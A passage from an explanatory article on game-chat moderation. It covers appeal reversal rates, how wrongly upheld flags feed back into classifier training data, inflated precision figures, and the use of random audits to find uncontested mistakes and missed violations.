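| 5% | Message and game records | 80% | 67% | 839 |
| 40% | Message and game records | 80% | 33% | 839 |
| 5% | Message and original flag | 10% | 9% | 979 |

The original reviewers were equally bad in all three rows, yet the reversal rate ranges from 67% to 9%. The rate halves between the first two rows only because more offenders appealed. The lowest rate, which a company might present as a good result, comes from the worst appeals process.

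A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. Roblox considers the severity of the violation, the user's reason for appealing and their behaviour on the platform, so it may shorten or lift the suspension of a player who broke the rules but has an otherwise clean record. Companies could make their figures much more useful by counting corrected mistakes separately from acts of leniency, and by publishing the number of penalties that players could have appealed.

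### Mistakes that return as training data

If Sam never appeals, the message may become training data and lead the classifier to score similar jokes higher. More of those jokes then reach the review queue, reviewers uphold some of the flags, and those jokes become training data too.

In the example, reviewers upheld 1,854 flags, 999 of them wrongly, so 54% of the new training examples of threats would be jokes or other innocent chat. Even with the best appeal reviewers in the table, 839 of the 999 wrong labels would remain after appeals. Roblox retrains on overturned decisions, but this can correct only the mistakes that someone contests.

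The same labels can hide the problem, because an operator that measures precision by counting upheld flags would get 1,854 out of 10,890, or 17%, about twice the true figure of 8.3%. If its reviewers deferred to the software more often, the measured precision would rise further, even though more innocent players would lose their chat.

A mistake could affect a system like Sentinel even faster, because a wrong entry in its violation index could influence scores as soon as someone adds it. Because the index is small, a few conversations between classmates that analysts mistook for grooming could affect the scores of everyone who writes in a similar way. Undetected grooming might also enter the index of ordinary chat, since a groomer whom nobody has caught has a clean record.

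Feedback from outside a company can help correct its moderation mistakes. NCMEC's examples of unclear reports helped Roblox train its moderators and revise their guidance. But NCMEC sees only the cases a company reports, and it can't tell a company such as Epic that a player was joking.

### Random audits

To find mistakes that nobody contests, an operator has to check randomly chosen cases. An independent auditor could score reviewers' reversals and also recheck a random sample of penalties, correcting the labels before anyone uses them for training.

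This takes little work where mistakes are common. In the example, where 54% of penalties are wrong, a random sample of 100 would estimate that share to within about ten percentage points. At five minutes a case, checking the sample would take a little over eight hours. The auditors should also sample cleared cases to find offenders whom reviewers let off, and check that cleared players can use their accounts. At Discord, that last check could have exposed the fault in May.

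Missed violations are much harder to find. The software in the example misses 100 violations among 989,110 unflagged conversations. Auditors who read 10,000 of those conversations at random would expect to find one violation, and more than a third of the time they would find none. They would also read the private messages of thousands of people whom nobody suspected, which opponents of scanning would see as proof that their objections are right.

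Auditors can read fewer conversations if they sample more heavily just below the threshold. If 80 of the 100 misses are among the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations, a sample of 1,000 of those would contain about four. The auditors would still need a smaller sample from the rest, because a new grooming tactic may get a very low score. To estimate the total number of misses, they would have to weight each group by its size. An operator could start with public chat, where reading a sample is less intrusive. But friends joke differently in private, and Sam might never have written that line in front of strangers.
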